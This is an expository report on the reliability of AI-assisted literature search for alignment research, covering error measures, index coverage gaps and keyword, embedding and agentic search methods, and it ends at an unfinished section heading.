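# Reliability of AI-assisted literature search and synthesis for alignment research

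## The stages of an AI literature review and how errors are measured

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals, and respect the limits, that their designers or users intend. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the definitions of alignment in use are not all compatible. Scientists also know little about whether today's systems have coherent goals or values, so much current work uses the working definition "ensuring that AI behaves as intended." That phrase could cover much of machine learning, which makes it hard to know whether a collection of the alignment literature is complete.

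Researchers increasingly use large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on text that can read, classify and write it, to collect papers. A researcher who asks such a system for earlier work on, say, deception in AI models may get a summary with citations within minutes. The system produces this summary in several steps, and the finished text seldom shows which step introduced an error. In *PARIS*, Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) built an open-source pipeline in which 15 specialized LLM agents turn a research question into a draft manuscript. When they audited two full runs, they found incomplete retrieval and counts that changed as one agent passed its work to the next, among other faults.

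### From index to synthesis

An AI literature review starts with an index, the collection of documents that a tool can search. An index usually holds records, which contain less than the works they describe. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021), a widely used guideline for reporting systematic reviews, distinguishes the record (a title, an abstract or both) from the report it describes (a paper, preprint or other document) and from the study that the report is about. One study can have several reports. If an alignment experiment appears first as a forum post and a year later as a conference paper, an index of conference papers will contain the study, but only a year after it first appeared.

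Search turns a question into queries and retrieves records from an index. Citation following, also called snowballing, starts from works already in hand and adds the works they cite and the works that cite them. Screening determines which of the combined records belong in the review, usually from the title and abstract first and then from the full text. Classification sorts the included papers by topic or method, and synthesis turns them into a table, a summary or a whole survey. In agentic search, which products often call deep research, an LLM plans queries, reads results and searches again. The steps then overlap, but each still happens and can lose papers, and the user may never see the rejected records.

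Search and citation following can add works to a review. Screening, classification and synthesis, as described here, only sort or describe the works they receive, so, as Cruz and colleagues put it, "a record missed at retrieval cannot be recovered at synthesis". Recall is the share of all relevant works that a process finds or keeps. If evaluators measure each stage's recall on the works that reached it, the recall of the whole chain is the product of the stages' recalls. *Sensitivity and Predictive Value of 15 PubMed Search Strategies* checked whether PubMed, a large index of biomedical literature, contained the studies included in 30 medical reviews. For the median review, it contained 85% of them. If a search then returned 80% of the relevant works in the index and a screen kept 95% of those, the review would end with 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.95, or about 65%, of the relevant works, even though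 the screen's own recall would be 95%.

Lin and Yeh (2026), in *meta-pipe*, make a similar calculation for a ten-stage pipeline: if every stage is 95% accurate and errors are independent, only about 60% of the final output is correct. They add that this substantially overstates the problem, because people correct errors at checkpoints and many errors do not compound. Checkpoints help less with omissions than with other errors, though. A person at a late checkpoint can remove a paper that does not belong, but has no sign that a paper is missing unless they already know of it.

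*Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis* (Harasgama, 2026) mapped evaluations of AI tools for literature reviews. Database searches returned 11,226 records, of which 3,385 were duplicates. Title and abstract screening cut the remaining 7,841 to 342, and full-text screening cut those to 208. Snowballing and a search outside the databases found 19 more records, 14 of which were included, for a total of 222. Even perfect screening of the database results would have missed those 14.

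This is also why designers of such pipelines tend to keep doubtful papers in the early stages. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used two LLM passes to find AI safety and AI ethics papers among 69,290 conference papers. The first pass was tuned to keep a paper whenever the model was unsure, because the second pass could remove a wrongly kept paper but a wrongly dropped one "would be lost". The first pass kept 8,374 papers, of which the second confirmed 2,182 as safety papers and 4,226 as ethics papers.

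Reviews can also lose papers at full-text retrieval, a step that doesn't assess relevance. In *SciLitBench*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) tracked one of their own reviews, in which 1,819 of 42,981 records passed title and abstract screening. They retrieved full texts for 1,012 of those, and the other 807 dropped out.

Most evaluations look at one stage at a time, which makes it easier to tell where an error arose. *MetaRigor* (2026) compared four systems across several later stages of a medical review but deliberately left out study selection. If each system had chosen its own studies, the later stages would have used different evidence, making it impossible to distinguish screening errors from later ones. However, a system can score well on one stage and still produce a poor review.

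### Six measures from one table

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 records, 200 are relevant. A screening tool keeps 95% of the relevant records and rejects 90% of the irrelevant ones.

| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool keeps | 190 (true positives, TP) | 980 (false positives, FP) | 1,170 |
| Tool rejects | 10 (false negatives, FN) | 8,820 (true negatives, TN) | 8,830 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

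Every common measure comes out of these four counts.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, or sensitivity | Share of relevant records kept | TP / (TP + FN) | 190 / 200 = 95% |
| Specificity | Share of irrelevant records rejected | TN / (TN + FP) | 8,820 / 9,800 = 90% |
| Precision | Share of kept records that are relevant | TP / (TP + FP) | 190 / 1,170 = 16% |
| Accuracy | Share of all decisions that are right | (TP + TN) / all records | 9,010 / 10,000 = 90% |
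| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.28 |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond what chance would give | (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) | 0.25 |

So the same tool, on the same pile, scores anywhere from 95% to 16%. Nothing is wrong with the arithmetic. The gap comes from prevalence, the share of relevant works in the pile, which is 2% here. There are 49 irrelevant records for every relevant one, so an error rate of 10% on the irrelevant side yields about five wrong inclusions for every right one. In general,

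precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

If half the papers were relevant, a tool with the same recall and specificity would have a precision of 90% and a kappa of 0.85. At 2% prevalence, it would need a specificity of about 98% to reach even 50% precision. In a test on real data, the screening model in *CARF* (2026) had a recall of 96.4% and a specificity of 85.7%. It was worse at rejecting irrelevant papers than the tool in the table, but its precision was 57% because 166 of the 1,000 records were relevant.

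A prevalence of 2% is ordinary. *Can large language models replace humans in the systematic review process?* (2023) cites earlier work that found an average of about 3% for systematic reviews, with a range from under 1% to 40%. In the sample of reviews used in *Automated citation searching in systematic review production*, the original searches had a median precision of 0.83%. Alignment looks similar, at least in machine learning conferences. The safety papers that Silva confirmed make up 3.1% of that collection, and *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* reports 2,328 safety papers among 55,794, or 4.2%, for a different set of conferences and years. Those are shares of whole conference programmes. A targeted search should return a higher proportion of relevant papers, though how much higher depends on the query.

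Accuracy suffers most from this. A tool that rejected all 10,000 records would find nothing but score 98%, eight points more than the useful tool. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) reanalysed published tests of LLM screening and found that gemma:7b had 96% accuracy on a biomedical review despite keeping none of the 172 relevant papers. On a software engineering review of 9,695 papers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best accuracy of the nine models, 94.4%, but lost 63% of the relevant papers. GPT-4o lost only 6%, though its accuracy was 81.7%. These models are old by now, but accuracy can be misleading for better models too, because the problem is in the measure.

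F1 ignores true negatives, so *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* (2026) also uses balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, which would be 92.5% for the tool in the table. F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight. Few reviewers would, because a wrongly included abstract takes only a few moments to read, whereas a wrong exclusion may remove a result from the review for good. Many prefer F2, which gives recall more weight and is 0.48 here. Reading the 1,170 kept records instead of all 10,000 avoids most of the labour, a saving that evaluators often report as "work saved over sampling". It also means losing ten papers, and none of the six metrics can determine whether the saving justifies that loss.

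Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* describes it as the proportion of agreement left after chance agreement is removed. The tool keeps 11.7% of the records, and 2% are relevant. If it kept records at random, it would correctly label 0.2% of records as relevant and 86.5% as irrelevant, so chance alone would give agreement of about 86.8%. The tool's actual agreement is 90.1%, which is 3.3 of the 13.2 percentage points available above chance, so kappa is about 0.25.

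The correction makes kappa hard to compare between collections. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners agree on 53 of 60 eyes. Kappa is 0.18 when nearly all the agreements are "yes" and 0.77 when they split evenly between "yes" and "no". A skew toward either answer can lower kappa. In Silva's second pass, two different models judged whether safety or ethics was a real concern of each paper. They agreed on 85% of papers, but kappa was only 0.46 because 77% of the papers reaching that pass were confirmed. A low kappa under such conditions is weak evidence of a bad classifier. Madeyski and colleagues argue that kappa suits comparisons between two fallible judges, such as two models or a model and a single reader, but should not be used when evaluators treat one set of labels as the truth. By their reasoning,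 kappa suits Silva's comparison but not the table above, where someone has already decided which 200 records are relevant.

### The reference standard

That declaration is the reference standard, the human-made list or set of labels against which evaluators score a tool. Evaluators can measure precision without a prior list by reading the 1,170 kept records and counting the 190 relevant ones. They do need one to measure recall, because its denominator also includes the ten relevant records among the 8,830 rejected ones and any that the search never returned. The tool's output doesn't show how many of these missed records there are.

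*Development and use of a content search strategy for retrieving studies* reports precision and the number of records a person must read to find one relevant one, because no reference standard could be obtained for the systematic review and two clinical guidelines it covers. The search for the systematic review returned 12,574 references, of which 252 (2%) were relevant, so a person had to read about fifty to find each relevant one. Without a reference standard, there was no way to calculate how many relevant studies the search missed. Adam (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Literature Search*, concludes more generally that evaluators can test automated search only in retrospect, against studies already known to belong in the review.

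Every recall figure is therefore relative to a list of studies that somebody compiled, and the way they compiled it can inflate the figure. In the PubMed study above, a median of 85% of the included studies were retrievable in PubMed, and the researchers used only the retrievable ones as their standard. That is a sensible way to compare PubMed queries with each other, but a query with 100% recall on this measure would still miss the studies that PubMed lacks.

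Human labels also contain mistakes. *Can large language models replace humans in the systematic review process?* cites error rates of 5% to 20% for people screening papers. If a tool keeps a relevant paper that the human reviewers overlooked, that counts as a false positive. The citation lists of published surveys, often used in place of proper labels, are worse in some respects because authors cite selectively. Even careful labelling involves compromises. Zabaleta and Lin labelled 2,000 records by hand, chose a combination of models that missed no relevant records in their evaluation sample, ran it on the other 40,981, and checked by hand only the 4,165 records it kept. They accepted the remaining 36,816 as irrelevant, though a check of 500 of those turned up two relevant ones. When they relabelled 250 records two to three months later, they agreed with their earlier labels 99.6% of the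 time, but they could have made the same mistakes both times.

For alignment, the standard a tool is scored against also depends on how safety is defined, and informed people disagree about that. Silva gave the model a deliberately narrow definition of safety, put general robustness work in another class, and calls this a design choice. Recall measured against those labels can't be compared directly with recall measured against broader ones.

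Even with careful labelling, recall is also limited because it counts every missed paper equally. *Outcome-based Evaluation of Systematic Review Automation* (2023) found that a review can sometimes reach the same results without all the relevant papers, and proposes scoring a tool by how much the results change when papers are missed. Conversely, a review with 95% recall can still reach misleading results if the missing 5% includes the only failed replication.

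### Three kinds of error

A review can mishandle papers in three ways, and the measures above suit some better than others. Recall measures omissions, which are relevant works missing from the finished review. A misclassification is a wrong label, such as filing a paper on medical image registration under alignment because its abstract contains the word "alignment". Precision, specificity and kappa describe misclassifications. These two kinds of error overlap, because a screening tool that labels a relevant paper irrelevant has misclassified it and also omitted it from every later stage.

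A misstatement is a false account of a work, or a citation to a work that does not exist. The table of four counts can't measure misstatements because it counts papers, not claims. Someone must compare each claim with the text it describes. A model that screens papers well may be poor at reporting what they say. Zabaleta and Lin tested 22 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on screening and then on extracting facts from the included papers. Accuracy was 0.97 for the year of publication, but even the strongest models recovered only 30% of the evaluation results that human annotators had marked and 25% of the limitations. The missing results and limitations are omissions from papers that the review did include, so a recall figure for papers would not reflect them.

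### Why the measurements come from systematic reviews

A systematic review answers a defined question using explicit, repeatable, documented methods. Under the PRISMA guideline, reviewers should name every source they searched and when, give the full search strategies, and explain how many people screened each record and with what software. Page and colleagues also ask for the number of records at each stage from first search to final inclusion, and for a list of studies that looked eligible but were excluded, with reasons. *PRISMA 2020 and PRISMA-S* (Rethlefsen and Page, 2022) describes a companion guideline that adds the number of records from each source. An evaluator can give an AI tool the same question and compare its results with the review's at each step.

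A review's excluded papers are as valuable as its included ones, because specificity can't be measured without known irrelevant papers. Narrative surveys, which are common in machine learning, typically list the works they cite but not those considered and rejected, so they can serve as a rough standard for recall but not for specificity. Even collections built from systematic reviews sometimes lack the excluded papers. Madeyski and colleagues found that two of the 24 software engineering reviews in the SESR-Eval benchmark came with only included papers, so any tool that kept at least one paper scored 100% precision on them.

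PRISMA calls for totals and near misses but not a decision for each of several thousand records, so benchmark builders depend on review teams that keep and release their individual decisions. Enough teams have done so to support large-scale tests. Zabaleta and Lin list the SYNERGY collection, which has 26 reviews and about 169,000 records. Most of the resulting evidence concerns screening. Of the 222 evaluations that Harasgama found, 62% dealt with title and abstract screening, 26% with data extraction and 19% with searching, and some covered more than one. Only 5% measured agreement between people and AI with statistics such as kappa. Many evaluators also publish less than their source reviews would allow. Of 29 papers on LLM screening that Madeyski and colleagues examined, 17 reported accuracy and only seven gave all four counts, though readers could reconstruct them for another four.

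## Where alignment research is published and what indexes miss

A search can't return a work that is missing from its index. In medicine the loss is often modest, since PubMed held 85% of the included studies for the median review, as noted above. Alignment research is harder to cover because much of it appears on websites that never send records to a scholarly index.

### Where the work appears

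Conference papers are the easiest to count. Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva confirmed, 97% appeared at seven machine learning and language processing conferences, and the rest at three ethics conferences. The yearly number rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. Many authors also post their papers on arXiv, a server for preprints (papers shared before or without peer review), and some papers appear only there.

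AI companies also publish on their own websites. Anthropic's interpretability team posts full papers and shorter monthly updates on a site called Transformer Circuits Thread. Most of the papers have arXiv versions, but the web pages often contain extra results. When a newcomer to the field had Claude build a database of safety papers by following citations, the database lacked two of the site's papers and had none from Distill, an online machine learning journal.

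Researchers also share alignment work on LessWrong, a discussion site with a large AI section, and the Alignment Forum, a smaller, more technical site linked to it. *Unintentional AI safety research* cites a 2022 survey by Thibodeau and colleagues in which about half the respondents called the Alignment Forum their primary platform for sharing research. Conferences have accepted far more safety papers since then, so the proportion may well have fallen. Still, some researchers deliberately avoid journals and conferences. In a comment on *Publish or perish*, a LessWrong post about academic publishing, one of them says they have worked full-time on alignment for two years without a peer-reviewed paper on it and have no immediate plans to write one.

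Forum members have urged each other to put suitable posts on arXiv so that Google Scholar shows them and counts their citations. One researcher who did this with three posts reported 57 citations for the first. But authors usually have to rewrite a post as a conventional paper before submitting it, and many posts remain only on forums.

Newsletters such as Import AI mix summaries of other people's work with commentary. Some research circulates only in shared documents and private chats, which indexes cannot access. The Shallow Review, an annual list of technical AI safety work, uses only public material, and its *Methodology* says this leaves it "off by some additional unknown factor".

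### What the indexes cover

OpenAlex, a free index, contains more than 320 million works, according to its *Works Overview*. *How it's built* lists OpenAlex's sources, which include the agencies that register DOIs (permanent identifiers for publications), PubMed, arXiv, and thousands of institutional repositories. A work enters the index through one of these sources, and *Getting indexed* tells publishers to register DOIs or have their repository added to those OpenAlex harvests.

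OpenAlex's *Sources Overview* says that the index deliberately has no quality threshold and that its criteria are closer to arXiv's than to those of selective indexes. OpenAlex automatically includes even poor papers in obscure journals, but it usually lacks Alignment Forum posts, however careful, because they have no DOI and the forum isn't a repository.

Semantic Scholar, run by the Allen Institute for AI, is the other large open index. It combines public and proprietary sources with text extracted from PDFs, and held over 200 million papers and 2.4 billion citation links when Kinney et al. (2023) described it in *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform*. The Allen Institute for AI's *Our Product* puts the number of papers at 214 million. Fred Hutch's library guide, *Semantic Scholar*, lists PubMed, arXiv and Springer Nature among the index's sources. Semantic Scholar should therefore cover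 conference papers and preprints well, but it is limited to papers.

Google Scholar accepts websites that consist "primarily of scholarly articles", a category that includes preprints and technical reports. A company's page of research papers could qualify, but a discussion forum apparently would not. However, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, which carries some AI safety research, once found that Google Scholar was returning its posts under the wrong titles. Google Scholar therefore includes some forum posts, but a researcher can't rely on it to find them.

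AI search tools often take their papers from these indexes. Elicit, which finds and summarises papers, draws on Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and PubMed for about 138 million papers in total. Undermind also uses Semantic Scholar. If both tools fail to find earlier work on an idea, the second failure adds little evidence that none exists, because they share an index. Deep research products that search the open web can reach forum posts but are not guaranteed to.

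OpenAlex lacks some arXiv papers, even though it names arXiv as a source. In a message to OpenAlex's user group, Miura (2025) estimated that about 24% of arXiv's computer science papers were missing, compared with under 2% for most other preprint servers where DOIs were available. Most of the missing papers were from 2007 to 2021, and Miura suspects they are missing because arXiv assigned no DOIs before 2022. This is one user's calculation, and a missing preprint may still have a record as a conference paper. If the estimate is roughly right, an OpenAlex search is more likely to miss early alignment papers than recent ones.

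Some preprints may be in OpenAlex but missing from its default search results. When OpenAlex changed its system in November 2025, it put repository records that matched no existing work into a separate "expansion" collection. OpenAlex's *Repositories* explains that API searches leave this collection out unless the query includes "corpus=all". An AI agent without this information will search only part of the index.

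### The Alignment Research Dataset

Alignment research is split between papers and posts, so Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau and colleagues (2022) collected both for *Researching Alignment Research*. Their collection became the Alignment Research Dataset. The paper is now mainly of historical interest, but its coverage problems are still instructive.

An algorithm grouped the documents into five clusters by the similarity of their text. The researchers named the clusters agent alignment (AI that acts in an environment), tool alignment (AI that turns an input into an output, such as a language model), value alignment, alignment foundations and AI governance. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, had no cluster of its own, but it is now the largest topic in Silva's collection, with 35% of the safety papers.

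They also trained a classifier to find alignment papers that their first collection had missed. That collection had shown the number of alignment papers on arXiv falling in recent years, which surprised the researchers. They found that the fall was spurious and corrected the problem in the published dataset. An index that misses recent papers can make a growing field look as if it is shrinking, and the researchers noticed the error because they already knew the field.

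*AI Alignment Literature* (2022) records that volunteers took up the dataset that September to make it searchable. *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, their description of it, reports 14,271 entries, each with the full text, title, authors, date and link. The entries include arXiv papers, selected forum posts, course readings, video transcripts, and whole blogs copied automatically, among them Transformer Circuits Thread, company research blogs and several newsletters. File sizes in StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset* give a rough idea of the balance between forum posts and papers, with 137 megabytes for the Alignment Forum and LessWrong together and 117 for arXiv. An index of papers alone would lack most of that forum text.

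The dataset's main weakness is poor maintenance. At some point in 2024, the volunteers had not uploaded new arXiv or forum files for nine months, or a new blog file for a year. In 2026 a maintainer wrote that the public copy was out of date and that the code needed work and did not yet collect comments. Forum comments often contain objections and corrections. The dataset is therefore useful for older posts and blogs, but a review that relied on it would miss most of the recent literature. In one count of three machine learning conferences, discussed below, three-quarters of the safety papers date from 2025 and 2026.

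### How many papers are about AI control?

The choice of venue can matter a lot when searching for research on AI control, which assumes that an AI system may be misaligned and looks for ways to get useful work from it without letting it cause harm. Two teams have used LLMs to count safety papers by topic at conferences, while the Shallow Review's list of control outputs includes preprints and posts.

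| Count | Period | What it covers | Safety works | Labelled as control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-conference count | 2019–2026 | Papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 2,328 | 9 (0.4%) |
| Silva | 2020–2025 | Papers accepted at ten conferences | 2,182 | 2 (0.1%) |
| Shallow Review | December 2024 – November 2025 | Papers, preprints and posts | About 800 links | 22 (about 3%) |

The Shallow Review found more work on control in one year than either team found in six or more years of conference papers. Someone who knew only the conference papers would think there was very little research on control.

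Timing can't explain much of the gap. Although the three-conference count goes back to 2019, 91% of its safety papers are from 2024 or later. The count also runs into 2026, which left time for many of the 22 outputs to appear at a conference.

Differences in labeling probably explain more of the gap. Each paper has a single main topic in both conference counts, so a paper about monitoring an untrusted AI could be counted under "monitoring" rather than "control", whereas the Shallow Review can list the same work under several headings. If every paper on monitoring counted as control, the three-conference total would rise from 9 to 62, or 2.7% of its safety papers, and Silva's from 2 to 20, or 0.9%. Adding the Shallow Review's 17 outputs on monitoring a model's written reasoning would bring its total to as many as 39, or about 5%. The Shallow Review's share is about twice that of the three-conference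 count under these broader definitions, compared with seven times under the narrow ones.

This adjustment is generous, since not all monitoring research is about control. The Shallow Review also leaves out most work on misuse and policy, which raises the share of everything else. A fairer comparison would check which of the Shallow Review's 22 outputs a conference accepted and what label each one received there. Until someone does that, the numbers support only the claim that conference lists miss a good deal of control research, but probably less than the raw counts indicate.

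### Missing abstracts, duplicates and delays

A review can miss a relevant paper that is in the index if its record is faulty. If the record has no abstract, for example, the screener can judge the paper only by its title.

Kim, Holst and Ginis (2026), in *One in Eight OpenAlex Abstracts Has Integrity Issues*, cite an earlier comparison in which OpenAlex had abstracts for 87% of papers, while two commercial indexes had them for over 92%. They also used Claude Opus 4.6 to check the text in OpenAlex's abstract field for 10,000 randomly chosen English-language journal articles. In 12% of cases, the text was not a valid abstract. Some fields held only a conclusion, others a citation or a website's menu, and many of the truncated texts stopped at exactly 200 characters.

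The share of abstracts rejected depends on how strict the judge is. When two people independently rated the same 1,000 abstracts, one rejected 6.8% and the other 23.1%. After discussing their disagreements they settled on 12.8%, and Claude's verdicts matched theirs 96% of the time. The rate for articles from 2020 to 2025, which is more relevant to alignment, was about 6%. However, the sample excluded preprints and uncited papers, which Kim and colleagues expect to be worse.

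Abstracts can also disappear after an index has collected them. According to *More open abstracts?*, OpenAlex gathers abstracts from publishers' deposits, PubMed and web pages. Augustyn (2023), in *Springer-Nature journals missing abstracts?*, reported that most Springer Nature papers in OpenAlex had lost their abstracts, including papers that had them in earlier releases. OpenAlex replied that it had been obliged to remove many. In *Blogpost comparing abstract coverage in Crossref and OpenAlex* (2024), Aaron Tay described similar gaps in two AI search tools. Undermind lacked some Springer abstracts, and Elicit had trouble with Elsevier's. These gaps probably affect alignment research less than medicine, because fewer alignment papers appear in those publishers' journals.

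Duplicates arise because one piece of research often has several versions. OpenAlex merges two records if they share an identifier, and otherwise compares titles and authors. If a repository gives its copy a new DOI and leaves out the publisher's, OpenAlex treats the copy as a separate paper. The duplicate wastes a reader's time and can split the work's citations between two records, making it look less important than it is.

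Title changes cause the opposite problem, in which a tool fails to find a paper that exists. For the three-conference count, researchers tried to download the full text of all 999 safety papers from 2026, but could not retrieve 45 because their titles had changed between the submitted and final versions. The paper by Kirchner and colleagues has different titles in its arXiv listing and its PDF, and the dataset's own description cites the PDF's title with an identifier that does not belong to the paper. A program that looked up that citation as written could report that the paper does not exist.

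Indexing delays are usually short. OpenAlex checks its repositories every day. Elicit's alerts use those daily updates, but its reports and paper search rely on weekly updates from Semantic Scholar and PubMed, so a new preprint can trigger an alert and still be missing from a search the same day. Formal publication takes much longer. Silva collected conference papers from 2026 but excluded them because several proceedings had not come out yet.

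### Restricting a review to peer-reviewed papers

Some literature reviewers avoid most of these problems by using only peer-reviewed papers. A conference publishes a complete list of the papers it accepted, so anyone can rebuild the same collection later and calculate what share of it concerns safety. No such list exists for the web. Conference records are also cleaner. Silva took abstracts from the official proceedings and had to drop only 54 of 69,344 papers because they lacked a usable abstract. Peer reviewers at the three large machine learning conferences also reject 70% to 80% of submissions, which removes some weak work, though no doubt some good work too.

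The research that indexes miss is not a random sample. Silva found only 28 papers on control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities and biological risk combined, or 1.3% of the safety papers, and concludes that the catastrophic risks that motivate the field are almost absent from its peer-reviewed output. That is a fair description of the conferences, but it understates how much these risks are studied, since the Shallow Review found 22 outputs on control alone in a single year.

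The restriction therefore suits a study of how conference research has changed over time, but it is a poor choice for finding out whether anybody has already tried an idea, because the earlier attempt may be a forum post, and a failed attempt is even less likely to have become a paper. In that case it is safer to collect everything, record which works have passed peer review, and filter afterwards. OpenAlex says it has no quality bar for the same reason, since users can remove weak material from an index but can't add back what it left out.

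## Searching by keyword, by meaning and with AI agents

A search can also miss works that are in the index. Researchers mainly use three methods: Boolean keyword search, which matches words; embedding search, which compares meanings; and agentic search, in which an LLM runs many searches in turn. "Alignment" is an awkward query for all three. It can also mean lining up two medical scans (image registration), matching stretches of DNA or protein (sequence alignment) or, in astronomy, how galaxies' shapes line up. Some work on getting AI systems to do what people want also never uses the word; some papers, for example, call the property "steerability".

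### Boolean keyword search

A Boolean query joins words and phrases with AND, OR and NOT. The search engine returns exactly the records that match the query, so anyone who runs it again on an unchanged index will get the same records.

Keyword search matches strings of letters regardless of their meaning. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how LLM agents fail, lists the single word "alignment" among its search terms. On arXiv, the reviewers searched four categories that exclude computer vision, where much work on image registration (aligning images) appears, so the term probably returned few irrelevant papers there. They also searched the Springer and Elsevier libraries, which cover biology and medicine, where the term would match many papers about genes and scans.

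The usual remedy is to require other words as well. The queries behind *AI safety* (2020), a count of publications in the field, included this one for value alignment, the problem of giving AI systems acceptable values:

("value alignment" OR "alignment problem") AND "artificial" AND "ethics"

This removes nearly all the papers on genes and scans, but also any alignment paper that never mentions ethics, as many technical papers don't. The query for corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to accept correction, similarly required the word "risk". A paper measuring the steerability of language models, meaning how reliably they adopt the behaviour a user asks for, could easily match neither query. Adding OR "steerability" would find such papers, but the searcher must already know that some researchers use the word, and the results would also include papers on steerable needles and antennas.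 NOT is riskier still, because NOT "image registration" excludes an AI safety paper that mentions image registration once in passing.

Professional searchers also miss papers this way. Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, describe a review of physical activity programmes whose team searched 15 databases with a filter for economic studies. The filter removed one eligible study that was in one of those databases and matched the rest of the query.

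A keyword can also bias a search toward one research community. *AI Deep Research Tools Reviewed*, a forum post testing AI search products, looked for early signs of any chronic disease. A Google Scholar search for the medical term "prodrome" mostly returned results from neurology and psychiatry, because those fields use the term. A search for "alignment" is similarly biased toward people who call their work alignment.

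### Embedding search and reranking

An embedding model turns each title and abstract into a list of numbers, called a vector, and places texts about similar things close together. The search engine usually computes these vectors in advance. When a query arrives, the engine turns it into a vector as well and ranks the papers by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖) = Σ qᵢdᵢ / (√Σ qᵢ² × √Σ dᵢ²)

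Here q is the query's vector and d is the paper's. Dividing by the vectors' lengths means only their directions matter. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and usually none of them has a readable meaning. But suppose there were only three, standing roughly for AI systems, human intentions and images. With numbers invented to show the arithmetic, two queries and two papers might compare like this:

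| Query | Paper on steerability (0.9, 0.4, 0.1) | Paper on aligning brain scans (0.3, 0, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| "keeping language models to their users' intentions" (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| "alignment" (0.5, 0.4, 0.6) | 0.77 | 0.83 |

Searching with the full sentence ranks the steerability paper first, even though the sentence doesn't contain the word "steerability". Searching for "alignment" alone ranks the brain scans first, because the model has to place the word somewhere between its various meanings. A researcher using embedding search should therefore describe the idea in a sentence.

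Embedding search also misses papers, but for different reasons. It ranks records instead of accepting or rejecting them, so a paper with unusual vocabulary may rank 900th, too low for anyone to see. It also represents a whole abstract with one vector, so if only one sentence in eight concerns alignment, the vector mostly reflects the other seven.

*ScholarQuest* (Pan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared search methods on 1,111 computer science queries, each describing the kind of paper wanted. Embedding search found 20.6% of the relevant papers within its first 100 results, compared with 8.2% for Google Scholar and 7.3% for Semantic Scholar's own search. Merging the embedding ranking with a keyword ranking raised this only slightly, to 21.2%. The comparison puts Google Scholar at somewhat of a disadvantage, because all the correct answers were arXiv papers and the embedding search ran on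 a collection of arXiv papers, while Google Scholar searched everything it holds.

Many systems then rerank the search results, using another model to reorder the papers. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026) gave several rerankers the same candidates and measured the share of a paper's real references that each placed in its first 100. Cosine similarity did best, with 22.2%. An LLM that wrote arguments for and against citing each candidate before scoring it from 0 to 100 reached 12.2%, but its list was more varied, scoring 79.7 against 65.3 on a measure that penalises repeated topics. A list sorted by similarity to the query tends to contain papers that resemble each other, so a more varied list might be better at finding steerability papers, though Sahu and colleagues did not test this.

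### Agentic search

In agentic search, the LLM uses each batch of titles and abstracts to write its next queries, and it often follows citations too. It stops when it judges that it has enough papers or when its budget runs out. Its queries usually run through keyword search, embedding search or both.

This loop can help with both vocabulary problems. If "alignment" returns papers about brain scans, the agent can add "language model". If a relevant abstract mentions "steerability", the agent can search for that next. *ScholarGym* (2026) reports that splitting a question into successive subqueries gave an F1 score 2.9 to 3.3 times that of a single query. In the larger comparison by Pan and colleagues, three agents found between 26.9% and 31.2% of the relevant papers in their first 100 results, compared with 21.2% for the best single search. When all returned results are counted, the agents'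 lead is smaller. They found between 29.0% and 35.2%, compared with 29.3% for plain embedding search.

An agent still has to encounter the new word somewhere. *INSPIRE* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this difficulty using 476 influential computer science papers. Agents received a description of the problem behind each paper, without its solution, and looked for earlier work that would help solve it. They could search only literature from at least three months before the paper appeared and submit up to ten papers. The correct answers were works that the paper cited and that LLM judges graded as contributing to it. Claude Opus 5, the best of the six models compared, found 21.5% of the correct answers. It found at least one for 72.3% of the problems, but at least three for only 32.1% of the problems that had three or more.

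Ding and colleagues also logged every paper that an agent saw, which shows where the losses occurred. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranked list, Claude Opus 5 could have scored 0.480 with the best selection and ordering of the papers it saw. The papers it submitted could have scored 0.386 in the best order, but scored 0.284 in the order it chose. So more than half of the possible score was lost because the agent never saw some of the relevant papers, and on 17.4% of the problems it saw none.

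Ding and colleagues point out that useful methods may be described in different words from the problem, and that an agent's early guess about what is relevant affects both what it searches for and what it keeps. An agent that takes alignment to mean training on human ratings is unlikely to search for steerability, and may reject a steerability paper that turns up anyway. The weakest model's searches returned nothing relevant on 56.1% of the problems. Training it on successful searches for other papers reduced that to 29.4%.

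Telling a search agent what to leave out can make its results worse. Pan and colleagues tested seven models on 100 of their queries, which researchers had checked and refined. The best model, GPT-5.6-Sol, found 81.7% of the relevant papers when the query named a task, dataset or experimental setting, but only 40.5% when the query set boundaries on what to include. In one example from the full set of queries, the query asked for work on remote data replication but not local replication. Three agents searched for the excluded topic, and none of them found any of the eight correct papers. The query "AI alignment, not image registration" has the same form, so describing only what is wanted is probably safer.

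A researcher checking whether an idea is new also needs to know how often an agent is right when it finds nothing. *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026) compares five search setups on 540 questions with one correct paper each. The comparison leaves out the benchmark's other 60 questions, which have no correct answer, so it doesn't measure how often an agent names a paper when none is correct.

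### Why recall differs so much between tests

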